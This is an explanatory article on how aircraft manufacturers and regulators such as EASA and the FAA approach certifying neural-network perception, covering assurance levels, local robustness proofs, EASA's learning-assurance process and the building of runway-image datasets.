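# How aircraft manufacturers certify the robustness of learned perception

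## What has to be certified, and why neural networks make it hard

Learned perception uses neural networks, trained on example images, to recognise things in camera footage. Aircraft manufacturers want it for jobs that pilots do by eye, such as finding the runway on approach or noticing a baggage truck ahead while taxiing. Before an airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to approve the design, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft's systems work in the conditions they can expect to meet. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both built their rules around software that people write line by line. Commercial aircraft carried no AI components in late 2024, even in entertainment systems, according to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat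 and Daw, 2024).

### How a network labels an image

Until 2020 Airbus ran a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, and recorded video on 400 flights over two years. The footage suggested that pilots would benefit most from help during taxiing, when they have to manage the flight plan, the aircraft and whatever is on the tarmac at the same time. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype perception classifier developed from this material. A perception classifier is a neural network that assigns an image, or part of one, to a class. The engineers cut a grey-scale square out of the video, centred on one object, and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels. The network labels the square Aircraft, Vehicle, Person or Negative (no object). It receives only the cut-out, so in service another component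 would have to find the object first. Airbus does not plan to put this particular network into a product.

To the network the image is a list of 1,024 numbers, one grey level per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and then applies a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative result by zero:

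$$v_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_l w_{j,l}\, u_l + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $u_l$ are the outputs of the previous layer, and $w_{j,l}$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of unit $j$. Elboher and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, 2 and −1, and no biases. One unit has weights 1.5 and −1, so it computes 3 + 1 = 4 and passes on 4. A second unit computes −2 and passes on 0. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first to get 4, which a final weight halves to 2. The Airbus prototype does the same with roughly 8,000 ReLU units. Its last layer produces one score for each of the four classes, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. "Feedforward" means that values pass in one direction, from pixels to scores. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network labels most of the example images correctly.

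A small change to the image can flip the answer because of the same arithmetic. Suppose one unit reads all 1,024 pixels, with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. Each pixel is shifted by 0.05, a twentieth of the range from black to white, making it lighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.005, but together they raise the sum by 5.12. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and would typically move the sum by about 0.16. So a change that a person may hardly notice can raise one class's score above another's, while random noise of equal strength leaves the label unchanged. Researchers call an image with such a small, harmful change an adversarial input. For certification, it is mostly the worst case that matters, whether or not an attacker produces it.

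### Two meanings of "certify"

Type certification is an aviation authority's legal approval of an aircraft design. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. The two are easily confused because papers on neural networks call models "certified" when no authority was involved. An authority approves an aircraft with its systems installed, never a network alone. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, points out that the proper word is "qualification" even for conventional software.

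A manufacturer can still include a proof in the file it submits. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA expects such proofs to become one accepted way of showing compliance, but that it considers current tools limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express.

### How authorities approve ordinary software

The process starts from harm. Engineers list what each aircraft function could do wrong, either by failing to work or by working wrongly, and grade each of these "failure conditions" by its worst credible effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory document that describes one accepted way to meet the rule on aircraft systems, attaches a probability to each grade. The grade also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The usual correspondence is this:

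| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
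| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The rule covers taxiing, and the manufacturer has to count the risk to nearby ground crew, where relevant, as well as to the people on board. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ for systems. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. The FAA still uses the number, but meeting it is not enough if experience suggests that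 the failure can happen, and no single failure, however improbable, may lead to catastrophe.

These probabilities suit parts that wear out, but a programming mistake is in the code from the first day and causes trouble whenever an input triggers it. Exhaustive testing would find the mistake in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that a complex system has too many states to test this way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for this reason. Instead of the numerical target set for hardware, software is given a DAL and must be developed with the rigor that level requires.

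Manufacturers work from three industry documents: ARP4761 for the safety assessment, ARP4754 for the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for the software. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the assurance levels in its certification plan, as the FAA asks in *AC 20-174* (2011). Engineers then refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code.

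An aircraft might, for example, need to sound a warning when a cabin door is open and the thrust levers are forward. The high-level requirement states this condition and how quickly the warning must sound. The low-level requirement specifies the sensor values and how to compare them. The code is a line or two. Traceability means that an inspector can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and back again. Tracing back from the code is just as important, because code with no requirement might do something nobody asked for. Testers also look for such code by running tests based on the requirements and measuring which parts of the code they exercise. How much of this evidence the manufacturer must provide depends on the DAL. The high-level requirements may be enough at level D, but the low-level ones also count from level C upwards.

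An FAA report that reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C found that the standard mostly doesn't explain why following it should produce safe software. At level D the argument rests on two claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. For many of the supporting objectives, neither the standard nor its companion document explains why meeting them is enough. They rest largely on practice. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a record of no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software approved under the standard. That record is impressive, but it doesn't count crashes caused by wrong requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a reading from one faulty sensor, and the fault lay in what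 engineers had specified rather than in how programmers had coded it. According to the FAA report, software is correct if it meets its requirements, and the safety assessment has to make sure that those requirements are the right ones.

### Where the trace stops

The same process is harder to apply to the taxiing classifier. The system requirement, to recognise a vehicle ahead, is easy to write. But the next level of requirements would have to describe what a vehicle looks like in pixels from every angle, in rain, at dusk, or half hidden behind a jet bridge, and nobody can write that description. Vidot and colleagues similarly argue that no text or model can describe every appearance of a runway under all weather, light and sensor conditions. Developers therefore collect images, possibly millions of them, and rely on the data to complete the requirement. They must then describe the operating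 conditions thoroughly and show that the images represent them.

Below that level, requirements can no longer be traced. The program that runs a trained network is a short, ordinary loop of multiplications and additions, which an inspector could easily trace. But what makes the network answer "vehicle" is in the weights, and no single weight implements any requirement. Luettig and colleagues describe the data as taking over the role of low-level requirements, but they still see a gap between what the developer specified and how the network behaves. Coverage fails in a similar way. A few images may run every line of the program, but this shows almost nothing about the weights, and studies that counted active units instead of lines of code did not find an equivalent measure. The ordinary method for discovering unintended behaviour therefore does not work on the weights.

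Pai points out that a neural network that no longer learns in service is deterministic: the same image always produces the same label, right or wrong. The link between the requirement and the network's behaviour is statistical, because the developer knows roughly how often the network errs on a sample of images but not which images it will get wrong. Some accounts instead blame randomness for the difficulty of certification, which is mistaken for a classifier like the Airbus prototype. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, argues that repeatable tests cannot verify a system whose output is "non-deterministic by design".

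That makes a failure probability meaningful for a network in a way it never was for conventional code. Pai defines it as the sum, over all possible inputs, of the probability of meeting each input on which the network is wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \ne g(x)]\,\Pr(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $N$ the network, $g(x)$ the right answer and the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The catch is that nobody knows $g$ for every image, or exactly how often each image will turn up at an airport. Pai expects authorities to demand both a DAL and a numerical target for learned components. Luettig and colleagues agree that one could put such reliability figures into the safety assessment, but they regard the calculation of them as an open research problem. EASA's own answer to the missing trace is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities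 meant to give confidence in the data and the trained model.

### Local robustness

One part of the missing specification does admit an exact statement. Whatever a vehicle looks like in general, if a given image shows a vehicle then a very slightly noisier copy of it shows a vehicle too. Let $x'$ be an image that the classifier $N$ labels correctly, and let $P$ be the perturbation set, all the altered versions of $x'$ that a test or proof has to cover. The network is locally robust at $x'$ if

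$$N(x) = N(x') \quad \text{for every } x \in P.$$

A common choice of $P$ lets each pixel change independently by at most $\varepsilon$, so that $|x_i - x'_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $i$. An image in $P$ that receives a different label is a counterexample. To prove robustness, a verification tool takes the network, the set $P$ and a set $Q$ of forbidden answers, here every class except the right one, and searches for an $x$ in $P$ with $N(x)$ in $Q$. If the tool establishes that none exists, the result is a robustness certificate for the original image. $P$ contains too many images to test each one. With 256 grey levels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each pixel away from the extremes can take 25 values, so a 32-by-32 image has about 10¹⁴³¹ altered versions.

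Not everyone agrees that every one of those versions should count. Levy and Perl prefer to estimate the probability that a random alteration flips the label, because aviation treats failures as natural accidents rather than attacks. This fits how engineers treat hardware, and it works on much larger networks. But the estimate depends on how well the random sampling matches what happens to real images, whereas a proof over all of $P$ holds for whichever alteration in $P$ occurs. The proof doesn't cover anything outside $P$, such as a raindrop on the lens, unless somebody has found a way to include raindrops in the set.

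Local robustness is different from accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. The Airbus prototype labeled 1,145 of 1,342 images correctly, or 85.3%. Local robustness concerns one image at a time, and Elboher and colleagues checked it only for those 1,145. They found the network much less robust to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Even if it had been robust at all 1,145, it would still have mislabeled the other 197. A network that labels every image "vehicle" is useless, but it is locally robust at every picture of a vehicle.

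Generalisation is a matter of images the network has never met. Statisticians express it as a bound on the gap between the error $\hat r$ that developers measure on a sample and the true error $r$ over everything the camera may record. Vidot and colleagues give the general form

$$\Pr\big(|r - \hat r| \le c\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

in which the margin $c$ depends on the number of samples, the complexity of the model and the accepted risk $\delta$ that the bound fails. This concerns an average over many scenes, and it presumes that the sample resembles the scenes in service. A robustness proof concerns every point in a tiny neighbourhood of one scene. Turn the truck by twenty degrees and many pixels change by far more than 0.05, so the new view lies outside $P$ and the proof has no bearing on it.

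The safety of the aircraft also depends on what the rest of the system does with the label. Pai works with an emergency braking system that uses a network to detect No Entry signs beside taxiways. Pilots are still expected to look out for the signs, so losing the system's alert is only a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The software also examines twelve successive detection results before it confirms a sign, so one misread image need not change the outcome. But because the network is deterministic, it may well misread all twelve images when they are nearly identical.

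Some wrong labels are also more dangerous than others. An aircraft that stops for obstacles would stop for a person labelled "vehicle" but might keep rolling if the person were labelled "negative", yet the definition above treats both errors as the same failure. An engineer can narrow $Q$ to the dangerous answers, but only after the safety assessment has identified them.

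## The development process regulators and standards bodies are writing

Nobody can trace a requirement into a network's weights, so EASA proposes to examine the process that produced them. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024) defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic steps developers take to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with "sufficient" generalisation and robustness, but the applicant and the agency still have to settle how much is sufficient.

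Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds another V to make a W. In the first V, engineers work down from the requirements through the data to training, then up to verify the trained model. In the second, they work down to put that model on aircraft hardware, then up to verify the result and build it into the system. The ordinary process still applies to everything that doesn't involve learning.

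The W covers slightly more than the network. EASA applies it to a "constituent", which is the model together with the ordinary software that prepares its input and handles its output. For the Airbus taxiing prototype, this could include the code that shrinks the cut-out to 32 by 32 pixels and the code that picks the highest score. The applicant first describes the whole process in a plan (objective DA-01) and then works through these steps:

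| Step | Takes in | Hands on | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | The system's requirements and safety targets | Requirements for the constituent, the ODD, and quality requirements for the data | DA-02 to DA-09 |
| Data management | The ODD and the data quality requirements | Labelled images in separate training, validation and test sets | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Training | Training and validation sets, a chosen architecture, target metrics | A trained model and a record of its training | LM-01 to LM-07 |
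| Verification of the trained model | The trained model and the test set | Performance figures for the safety assessment, and a description of the final model | LM-08 to LM-15 |
| Implementation | The model description, limits on memory and running time | An "inference model" that runs on the aircraft's hardware | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
| Verification of the implemented model | The inference model and the test set | Evidence that it performs as the trained model did | IMP-06 to IMP-10 |
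| Integration | The inference model, the sensors, the surrounding system | A constituent that meets its requirements | IMP-11, IMP-12, DA-10 |

### Requirements, data and training

The system's designers start from the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work. The ODD refines this domain for the constituent and adds conditions that affect a camera's images, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The ODD may also be narrower than the operational domain. For example, an aircraft can taxi in fog even if the network's ODD excludes fog, but then the requirements must include a way to detect that the aircraft has left the ODD.

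Later steps produce new requirements. For instance, developers might discover during training that a person must be at least ten pixels tall in the image for the network to detect them. No aircraft-level requirement mentions pixels, so EASA has applicants pass every such "derived" requirement back to the safety assessment, where someone can work out what it means for a mechanic standing far away.

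At the end of the data step, developers divide the data into three sets. They adjust the weights with the training set, choose between candidate models with the validation set, and keep the test set aside. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

Before training, the applicant fixes the acceptable levels of robustness and stability and confirms that the network will not go on learning in service, which EASA does not accept at this stage. The most ambitious objective here is LM-04, under which the applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds", a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than it did in development. EASA gives a classical example:

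$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

$G$ is the gap between the error on the training images and the expected error in service, $n$ is the number of training images, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of images to which the family can fit every possible labelling. With $d$ = 100,000, which is modest for a neural network, and a million training images, the bound is about 0.55, so it can't rule out that a network with no training errors gets half its images wrong in service. Bringing the bound below 0.01 would take about twelve billion images. EASA concedes that for large networks such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it points to bounds that developers can compute from a large separate test set, whatever the complexity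 of the model.

### Stability, robustness and formal methods

Verifying the trained model depends on the test set staying unseen. EASA warns that if the model falls short and the developers change the data or the settings, they may need a new test set, presumably because the old one has influenced the design.

The objectives that bear most directly on robustness are these:

- Under LM-11 the applicant provides "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". The concern is whether training would produce a similar model if some of the images were different, some labels were wrong, or the weights started from other random values.
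- Under LM-12 the applicant verifies the stability of the trained model, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". This is about small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, in normal cases as well as at the edges of the ODD.
- Under LM-13 the applicant verifies "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The test cases include snow and fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and adversarial inputs.

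IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat LM-12 and LM-13 for the model on the aircraft's hardware.

EASA's vocabulary differs from that of the research literature. A proof of local robustness falls partly under LM-12, which covers small pixel changes, and partly under LM-13, because searching for the worst such change resembles adversarial testing. The difference matters when an applicant chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest change per pixel, because EASA wants the perturbation size used for stability metrics to represent the ODD. The applicant would therefore have to derive $\varepsilon$ from something like measured camera noise, and could not just report the largest value at which a verification tool succeeds.

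Formal methods prove properties of a design mathematically, and can produce robustness certificates. EASA considers these methods a promising way to show compliance with LM-13, but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image, whereas LM-12 extends to the whole ODD. A certificate can still replace many noise tests around an image, but the applicant then has to explain why the chosen images represent the rest.

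EASA also suggests using the same tools to search for counterexamples, which developers then add to the training data before retraining the network. This may well make the network more robust, but certificates for the old network don't apply to the retrained one. A counterexample made from a test image would also carry test material into the training set.

### Onto the aircraft's hardware

After training, engineers freeze the model's weights, remove whatever was needed only to adjust them, and convert the model to a format that the target computer can run. They may also shrink it by removing parts of the network (pruning) or storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). Both can change the model's outputs, so EASA wants developers to assess the effect before they verify the trained model. During implementation, EASA allows only changes that preserve the model's behaviour and performance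 within a stated tolerance.

Existing rules start to apply again at this stage. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, and EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of it. Existing hardware guidance covers many kinds of chip but not graphics processors, whose parallel operations can interfere with each other in complicated ways.

Under IMP-06, the applicant must also show that the installed network behaves like the one that passed verification. Engineers can run the same test images through both versions and compare the results. Agreement on those images doesn't guarantee agreement on others, and EASA expects applicants to need more specific methods, such as formal ones. Formal methods may suit this comparison better than they suit perception in general, because the two networks are nearly identical and nobody has to define what a vehicle looks like. The comparison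 also matters for robustness certificates, because a verification tool computes each certificate for particular weights. If the installed version rounds those weights or its sums differently, the certificate applies to it only if someone has shown that the rounding cannot change the label.

For integration, engineers test the constituent on the target computer and then in its subsystem, with representative connections to the camera and other equipment. EASA adds a review called "verification of verification", in which the applicant rechecks the ODD, the data sets and the tests for gaps. Among other things, the performance tests must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. With ten parameters divided into four ranges each, that makes 720 combinations, compared with about a million for all ten parameters together. Testing 720 is feasible, but it can miss problems that arise only when three conditions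 occur together, such as a wet taxiway, a low sun and a half-hidden truck.

### AI levels and the ceiling on criticality

The number of objectives that apply depends on the DAL and on how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system may improve a person's perception (1A) or help with a decision (1B), but the person carries out every action. A Level 2 system can also act by itself under the oversight of a person, who can override it at any time. EASA calls this human-AI teaming and divides it into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring it from a distance (3A) or no one monitoring it (3B). In a summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user.

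The levels specify little about how well the network must perform. A classifier that warned the crew about a truck during taxiing would be Level 1, and the same classifier would be Level 2 if it were connected to the brakes and a pilot could override it.

The stricter limit is on criticality. In Issue 2, EASA says it will initially accept no learned component at DAL A or B, and none above DAL D if it uses unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. EASA's reasons are that operational experience is still limited and that there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Manufacturers therefore have to design the system so that if the component mislabels something, the result is a major failure condition at worst, for example because the pilots are still looking out of the window. Engineers also may not lower the assurance level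 of individual items inside the constituent.

### From a research project to draft rules

The W-shaped process comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing camera-based landing guidance. Their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), introduced the process and focused on data, training and generalisation. The second, in 2021, covered implementation and explainability, using the detection of other aircraft as its example. Issue 2 still relies on the 2020 report for generalisation bounds, instability in training, and one method for checking whether data are representative. It also applies parts of the guidance to example systems, including Daedalean's landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing system.

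EASA published Issue 1 of the concept paper in December 2021, for Level 1 only, and Issue 2 added Level 2. Neither is generally binding, and Issue 2 states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can, however, make the guidance binding on a single project through a special condition, which is an additional requirement for a design with a feature that the existing rules did not foresee. According to its AI Roadmap 2.0, EASA was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied on this basis and expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

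EASA is drafting general rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that those requirements apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and covers Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

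Even if EASA adopted that text unchanged, it would only be a general framework. A second proposal is meant to fit it into the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned this for 2026, and in September Ryan still described it as a future step. EASA intends to amend rules including those on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications, which set technical requirements for aircraft designs.

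The concept paper has meanwhile moved ahead of the rulemaking. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. This draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a further change could let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A runway detector that prevents more accidents than it causes might then qualify for the lower level. But the applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit first, and for rare accidents that could be as hard as demonstrating reliability.

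As of December 2026, a manufacturer with a perception classifier must comply with the existing rules for aircraft systems and any special condition EASA sets for its project. The concept papers are guidance, and NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 are drafts.

### The joint industry standard

Authorities seldom write the detailed engineering methods themselves. For conventional software, an industry committee wrote DO-178C, and the FAA and EASA each recognised it as a way to comply. Two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an equivalent standard for machine learning. In April 2021, the committee published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which analyses the gaps in existing standards. The new standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

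The SAE and EUROCAE draft closely follows EASA's W-shaped process and uses the same concepts of a constituent and learning assurance. It leaves ARP4754 in place for the system and DO-178C for the software that runs the model. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue covers only supervised models that stay fixed in service, at DAL C or below. It excludes information security and human factors.

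In the presentation, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and acceptance of some error. A classifier can meet such a threshold and still misclassify particular images, so neither label quite fits. Pai's pairing of a DAL with a numerical target addresses this problem more directly.

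The standard has not yet been published. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027, so early users may have to work without them at first.

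Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that both authorities have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking and wants the text to reflect a wide range of industrial practice. The FAA objects to the emphasis on the development process and would prefer more evaluation of the finished model.

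### The FAA's approach

The FAA has written no counterpart to the W. Its main document is the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out a strategy rather than detailed certification rules. Its principles, listed in FAA (2024) slides, include using existing regulation as much as possible and proceeding in small steps, learning from each. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will start with learned AI. EASA's roadmap runs from pilot assistance this decade to fully autonomous airliners around 2050, but the FAA's gives no dates (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

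The safety rule for aircraft systems can stay as it is, but an applicant using machine learning needs new kinds of evidence to satisfy it. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA agrees on the evidence case by case in an issue paper, which records how one applicant will handle a novel problem.

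Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a completed example. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a function at DAL D so that it and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence at little risk. Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The network got no reduction in requirements for being only one component of a larger system.

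This shows that the existing procedure can accommodate a neural network, but the example is a weak precedent for cameras. When a network replaces an algorithm, engineers can run the old algorithm to find the right answer for as many inputs as they like, but nobody has an algorithm that gives the right label for every picture of a taxiway. A cruising-altitude calculation also has far fewer inputs than the 1,024 pixels of even a tiny image, so covering their range with data is much easier.

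For other projects, the FAA has told industry that it wants applicants to set requirements for a trained model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Sensitivity is the closest of these to local robustness. A certificate for the taxiing classifier could serve as evidence for a sensitivity requirement, but the applicant would first have to define how much sensitivity is acceptable.

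In practice, the FAA puts more emphasis than EASA on the finished model and less on how it was trained. EASA also tests the finished model, under IMP-08 to IMP-10, and Collins had to tell the FAA about its training process. But a developer with poor training records and an excellent deployed model would probably find the FAA easier to persuade. Both kinds of evidence are useful, because developers have to test the finished network to show that it recognises people at dusk, and the test can't show that they kept the test images out of training.

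Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, which may be a reason to discount the warning somewhat, but manufacturers will have to duplicate work as long as the authorities ask for different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the United States and the EU accept each other's certification findings. Neither would raise the current limit of DAL C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through a safety argument for a learned system at DAL A, the strictest level, though EASA would not currently approve such a system.

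## Defining the operating domain and collecting images to cover it

EASA's process starts from the ODD, so a developer has to turn a phrase like "works at airports by day" into parameters with units and limits. Under Objective DA-03, the developer lists these parameters and, where possible, traces each one to a condition of the whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't prescribe a method for finding these parameters. The developer later uses the same list to decide which images to collect and whether there are enough.

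One well-documented example is a visual approach to a runway. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, several of whom work for Airbus, worked through one in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), for a landing aid with a camera in the aircraft's nose. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry then gives the aircraft's position. The paper's ODD is for the network that draws the box.

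### Parameters and ranges for one approach

Three parameters give the aircraft's position: its distance from the runway threshold, its angle to the left or right of the centreline (the lateral path angle), and how steeply it is coming down towards a point just beyond the threshold (the vertical path angle). Pitch, yaw and roll give its attitude. Cappi and colleagues set a range for each of the six and call the result the "generic landing approach cone". Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, changed the ranges and made yaw and roll depend on distance:

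| Parameter | 6,000 to 4,500 m | 4,500 to 2,500 m | 2,500 to 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral path angle | ±3° | ±3° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | 1.8° to 5.2° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | −15° to +5° | −15° to +5° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw | ±24° | ±24° | ±18.5° |
| Roll | ±30° | ±15° | ±10° |

The ODD also requires clear daylight and a runway with a "piano", the row of white stripes at its threshold.

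Suppose a developer divides each of the five ranges of angles into four bands. With the three distance segments, that gives 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 combinations. A product would probably need to cover more than clear daylight, and three levels of light (day, dusk, night) and five kinds of weather (clear, cloud, rain, fog, snow) raise the total to 46,080. One image of each combination at each of the roughly 980 runways in LARD 2.0 would mean 45 million images. The bands are also coarse, with each band of roll 15° wide at long range. In steps of 1° and 100 metres, position and attitude alone have about 36 million combinations. The count therefore depends mostly on how finely the developer divides the ranges, and the developer has to argue that the network behaves much the same throughout each band.

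EASA's rule that performance tests cover all pairs of parameters is far easier to meet, because this example has only 419 pairs of values. Images taken in clear daylight can cover at most 267 of them.

The network receives pixels rather than distances or roll angles, so engineers also have to express the ODD in terms of the image. The camera's geometry gives an exact conversion for position and attitude. In a 1,024-pixel-wide image with a 60° field of view, as in a sample scenario from LARD 2.0, a 45-metre-wide runway is about seven pixels across at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres. Weather has no such formula, but Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into ranges of brightness and contrast. They want a rationale for the translation and note that the right distribution may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal.

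The source of the images can also change the ODD. Cappi and colleagues chose Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery and could not show bad weather or a realistic night. They therefore added "clear daylight" to the ODD and passed the restriction back to the system level. In a product, pilots would be allowed to use the function only in clear daylight because of a limitation in the image generator.

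### Filming real airports

The taxiing classifier's images came from Airbus' ATTOL project, for which Elboher and colleagues count 400 filmed flights. Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports over 500 test flights, including about 450 for raw video and another six with five automatic takeoffs and landings each. Neither count shows how many airports, runways and kinds of weather the cameras recorded, which matters more than the discrepancy. Airbus (2026) describes the landing function that grew out of this work as still in research and far from commercial certification.

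Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley, collects images with its own small aircraft. Its early flights stayed mostly on the west coast of the United States, and Acubed's *The Next Phase of Data Collection* says this tied its models to the geometry and surroundings of one location. Acubed then expanded to airports across the country. According to its *Advancing Airfield Safety*, one campaign at Dallas-Fort Worth produced 1.3 million images in five taxi sessions over three days. The team planned the sessions around likely conflicts, such as crowded gates, narrow taxiways and service vehicles near active runways. But successive frames from a taxiing aircraft are nearly identical, and all the images from the campaign show the same airport in the weather of those three days.

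Rare events are even harder to film. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* gives the example of an elephant on the runway, which has happened at an African airport. Acubed adds synthetic images to cover lens flare, the light of a solar eclipse and snow in San Francisco.

### LARD and LARD 2.0

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection) because they knew of no public dataset of runways seen from the front of an aircraft. It had 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways and a test set of about 2,200 synthetic and 103 real images, so less than 1% of its images were real. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2024) released an enlarged version with over 17,000 synthetic images and more than 1,800 real ones, which raised the share of real images to roughly one in ten.

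Each label gives the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. For a synthetic image, a program uses the camera's known position to project the corners' geographic coordinates into the picture, so people have to locate each runway's corners only once. The real images come from internet landing videos that lack camera data, so people marked the corners by hand.

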